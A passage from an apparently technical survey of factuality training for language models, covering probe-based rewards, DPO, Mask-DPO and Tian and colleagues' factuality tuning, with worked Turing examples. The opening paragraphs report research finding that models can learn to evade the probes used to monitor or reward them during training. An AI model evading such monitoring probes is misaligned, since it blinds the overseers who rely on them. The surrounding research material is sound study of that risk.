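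Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. Using these probes to choose the best of 32 corrections fixed about 23% of the detected errors, the same as with the frozen copy. The probes that find hallucinations caught 62% of them before training and 61% after. But those probes did not supply the reward, so training put less pressure on the model to evade them. The researchers warn that longer optimisation might still teach a model to evade the probes.

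Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured the accuracy of probes that supplied the training signal for reducing toxic language in Gemma-3-1B. In the first of their two methods, a probe picked the least and most toxic of five responses to a prompt, and the model learned to prefer the less toxic one. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. After training, the probe still rated a toxic response as more toxic than a harmless one 97.7% of the time, and a separate probe not used in training did so 93.8% of the time.

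The second method added the probe's score directly to the loss while the model learned from toxic comments, so the training signal passed through the probe and could change the activations directly. The probes' accuracy on the same measure was 94.2–95.8%, compared with 97.4% after the same training without the penalty. New probes trained on the changed model reached 95.7–97.3%, so the information was still present in a slightly different form.

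These drops are small, but Wehner and Fritz used one small model, ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. They also cite concurrent work by Gupta and Jenner, who found that models learned to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning, while probes that use attention to combine information from several tokens were harder to evade. Prasad and colleagues' reward probes use attention in this way, so their results may not apply to linear probes, which are simpler and take less compute.

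## Learning from pairs of texts instead of rewards

GRPO and BALTO both need a verifier to check new responses throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead learns from a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, so all the checking happens before training starts. Ordinary DPO labels each response as a whole, so it also makes false sentences in preferred responses more likely and true sentences in rejected responses less likely. Mask-DPO, a variant, leaves those sentences out of training.

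### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward with a KL penalty. The best policy for that goal is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the same form that applies to Binary RAR. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

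where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Substituting the formula for the reward gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model. If the implicit reward of a response is

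$$h_\theta(y) = \beta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

then the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Training therefore needs no separate reward model and no new responses.

For one pair, the update is

$$\beta\, w\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

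where $w$ is the sigmoid of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the preferred one's. At the start both implicit rewards are 0 and $w$ is 0.5. Once the preferred response leads by 2, $w$ is about 0.12, and the pair has much less influence.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so $w$ applies equally to all of them. Consider two short versions of the Turing answer:

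- Preferred: "Turing was born in 1912. He studied at King's College. He died in 1955."
- Rejected: "Turing was born in 1911. He worked at Bletchley Park. He died in London."

Turing died in 1954 in Wilmslow, Cheshire, so the preferred version has two true sentences and the rejected one has only one. DPO makes the false sentence "He died in 1955" more likely and the true sentence "He worked at Bletchley Park" less likely.

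The first sentence works better because both versions begin "Turing was born in 19", so the updates to those tokens cancel exactly and leave a direct contrast between "12" and "11". After that, the contexts differ, so the updates to identical words no longer cancel exactly.

### Factuality tuning with automatic labels

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO to reduce factual errors without human labels. They had Llama-1-7B write ten biographies for each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, they labelled the one with the higher factuality score as preferred, and they dropped ties.

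One score was the share of claims that Wikipedia supported according to FActScore. The other used no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. This measures how sure the model is about the subject of the claim. If 15 of the 20 answers give Turing's birth year as 1912, the score is 0.75 whether the biography says 1912 or 1911. The method can therefore teach a model to avoid facts it is unsure about, but it cannot directly favour the right year.

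The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per response for Llama-2-7B, on people and medical conditions that were not in the training data. Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned this model on the sampled responses.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
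| DPO, Wikipedia score | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| DPO, confidence score | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to produce the Wikipedia labels and to measure these results, so they also asked people to check responses from Llama-1-7B. In those checks, the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers, which suggests that the improvement was real.

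Tuning also changed how the models wrote. GPT-4 usually judged the tuned models' answers less conversational, and one example gave accurate biographical facts out of chronological order. Counting correct facts does not penalise a confusing order, even though it can mislead readers.

### Leaving the wrong sentences out of the loss

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, label each sentence and then keep only the true sentences of the preferred response and the false sentences of the rejected one:

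$$M_w = \sum_{i\ \text{true}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j\ \text{false}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}.$$

Here $s_i$ is a sentence of the preferred response and $s_j$ is a sentence of the rejected one. The loss is $-\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(\beta M_w - \beta M_l)]$. The masked sentences remain in the context for later sentences, but training does not directly change their probability.

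| Sentence | Response | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turing was born in 1912." | Preferred | Raises | Raises |
| "He studied at King's College." | Preferred | Raises | Raises |
| "He died in 1955." | Preferred | Raises | Ignores |
| "Turing was born in 1911." | Rejected | Lowers | Lowers |
| "He worked at Bletchley Park." | Rejected | Lowers | Ignores |
| "He died in London." | Rejected | Lowers | Lowers |

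Mask-DPO no longer rewards the false date of death for being in the better answer, but it doesn't penalise it either. Masking also removes some useful cancellation between the two responses. If both opened with the same true sentence, ordinary DPO would leave that sentence's probability unchanged, but Mask-DPO would raise it. The derivation of DPO from the RLHF objective also no longer applies, because the masked sums don't cover complete responses.

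Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. The model wrote several answers to each question, and ANAH-v2, a model built to detect hallucinations, labelled every sentence. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences formed a pair. The tests used 177 questions on other topics from the same collection, plus 183 biographies. Unlike ANAH-v2, FActScore scores statements smaller than a sentence.

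| Training | Questions: ANAH-v2 (%) | Questions: FActScore (%) | Biographies: FActScore (%) | Correct facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.19 | 19.43 | 30.29 | 16.83 |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 56.83 | 22.67 | 37.97 | 15.93 |
| DPO with ANAH-v2 labels | 68.44 | 23.43 | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53 | 25.56 | 39.39 | 12.16 |

Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the mask, which added 9.1 points on ANAH-v2's measure but only 2.1 on FActScore's. The smaller gain is the safer estimate because ANAH-v2 also labelled the training pairs. On both measures, ordinary DPO accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement and the mask for the rest. The trained models' scores are averages over five replications.

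On biographies, Mask-DPO halved the number of incorrect facts but also removed 28% of the correct ones. Tian and colleagues' method came within 1.5 points of Mask-DPO's score and lost only 5% of the correct facts. Choosing pairs by the share of true sentences may encourage the loss of correct facts, because a response consisting of one true sentence scores 100%.

Results also depended heavily on how the pairs were written. When another model, InternLM2-7B, supplied the responses, the ANAH-v2 score was only 59.43%. In a third version, Llama wrote the preferred responses with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected ones without it. The preferred responses should have been more accurate, yet the trained model scored 39.43%, worse than before training, and wrote more than twice as many sentences. Gu and colleagues blame the mismatch between the prompts. The model may have learned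 to write as much detail as it would with the document, but without the facts to support it.

Adding topics helped more than adding questions on the same topics. With a third of the data, one question on every topic gave 69.03%, compared with 65.04% for three questions on each of a third of the topics. Training on topics close to those in the test also worked better than training on distant ones, by 4.5 points when distance was measured using Llama's internal representations.

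Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that training changes how the model's knowledge is organised. As further evidence, they use ANAH-v2 to pick the best of $N$ answers from the model before and after training, and argue that the gap between the two does not close as $N$ grows. In their results, however, the gap shrinks from 22.9 points with one answer to 13.1 with 256. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from making the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce.

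### Whether DPO finds the responsible tokens by itself

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that DPO learns credit for each token even when the labels cover whole responses. They treat text generation as a sequence of token choices and show that the best policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

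where $V^*$ is the value of a partial text, adjusted for the KL penalty. The left side is the token's implicit reward. If the only reward comes at the end, $r_t$ is 0 for every earlier token, so the implicit reward is simply the change in value that the token causes. It is also a form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

Suppose the reference model has a 60% chance of completing an error-free answer after "Turing was born in 19", 78% after "1912" and 6% after "1911". If an error-free answer gets a reward of 1, any other answer gets 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies each token's probability by almost exactly the chance of an error-free answer after that token divided by the chance before it. The probability of "11" is multiplied by 0.06/0.60, so it falls from 25% to 2.5%, and the probability of "12" rises from 75% to 97.5%. A token that does not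 affect the chance of an error-free answer keeps its old probability.

This describes a policy that fits the preferences perfectly, and whether training produces one depends on the data. In a single pair, all the tokens of a response have the same weight, so a model can learn to credit the year specifically only from many pairs in which other details vary. If wrong years appeared mostly in long biographies, a model could fit most of the labels by making long biographies less likely. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how close the learned credit is to the true credit.

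The argument also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which two responses of nearly equal quality each win about half the time. In Tian and colleagues' pairs, the response with the higher score always wins, however small the difference.

The published evidence is mostly qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then altered a correct summary about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards changed at the altered words and hardly anywhere else. The post contained the right details, so the model could find these errors by comparison, which it cannot do when it writes from memory.

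Gu and colleagues' mask is an indirect test of whether DPO had learned to assign credit accurately from their pairs. If it had, removing the mislabelled sentences should have helped very little, but removing them produced about a third of the gain.

### Stored pairs compared with new responses

Two of the studies that trained on newly sampled responses also included DPO. Wen and colleagues applied Tian and colleagues' method to Llama-3.1-8B to compare it with RLFH, and *BALTO* reports DPO results for Qwen3-8B. The first row of the table gives the average FActScore on three tests, and the other rows give the percentage of responses without a false claim. For training on new responses with one score each, the table uses the results from RLFH's response-level reward and BALTO's graded GRPO.

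| Test | Untrained | DPO | New responses, one score each | New responses, finer signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLFH, average | 63.9 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 68.6 |
| BALTO, ConFiQA | 68.2 | 72.8 | 94.5 | 97.5 |
| BALTO, RAGTruth | 40.4 | 52.4 | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| BALTO, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6 | 41.4 | 91.7 | 92.5 |

The two studies differ on how much sampling new responses helps. In RLFH's experiments, it made almost no difference until the reward became finer, and DPO kept more correct facts per biography than the response-level reward did (18.1 against 15.9). In BALTO's experiments, sampling new responses and giving each a single score produced most of the improvement, possibly because the models had documents containing the answers and so had much more room to improve than a model working from memory.

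DPO also made answers worse in BALTO's tests. On RAGTruth, it scored only 11.6% for informativeness, which measures whether a response keeps enough information compared with the untrained model's. On ConFiQA, answer accuracy fell from 70.6% to 62.0%. But these comparisons do not isolate the effect of new responses, because GRPO also received much more feedback, with verdicts on eight new responses per prompt throughout training, and Gu and colleagues found that DPO depends heavily on the choice of pairs.

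### Errors that the pairs do not contain

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues explain why this is common. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implicit reward equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so the average cannot be positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. If the reference model then writes responses like those, their average log-probability has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model.

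The lost probability goes to text that may not appear in any pair. Suppose the probability of "12" falls from 75% to 60% and that of "11" from 25% to 5%. The loss improves, because "11" has fallen by a larger factor, but 35% of the probability has moved to other endings, such as "13". No stored pair marks 1913 as wrong. If training used newly sampled responses, the model would soon write 1913 and a verifier could reject it. Masking doesn't help here, because it only selects among sentences already in the data.

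Gu and colleagues' experiment with InternLM's responses suggests that a model learns less from errors it would not make itself. The experiment is only a rough guide to this problem, since a model's errors late in training are probably more like its own earlier errors than like another model's. Tian and colleagues' Llama-2 model improved a great deal when trained on pairs written by Llama-1, but they had first fine-tuned it on those responses, which would have made its own writing more similar to them.

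Developers can correct new errors by pausing training at intervals to sample and label new pairs from the updated model. Each round requires another set of fact checks, which brings back some of the work that developers use DPO to avoid.
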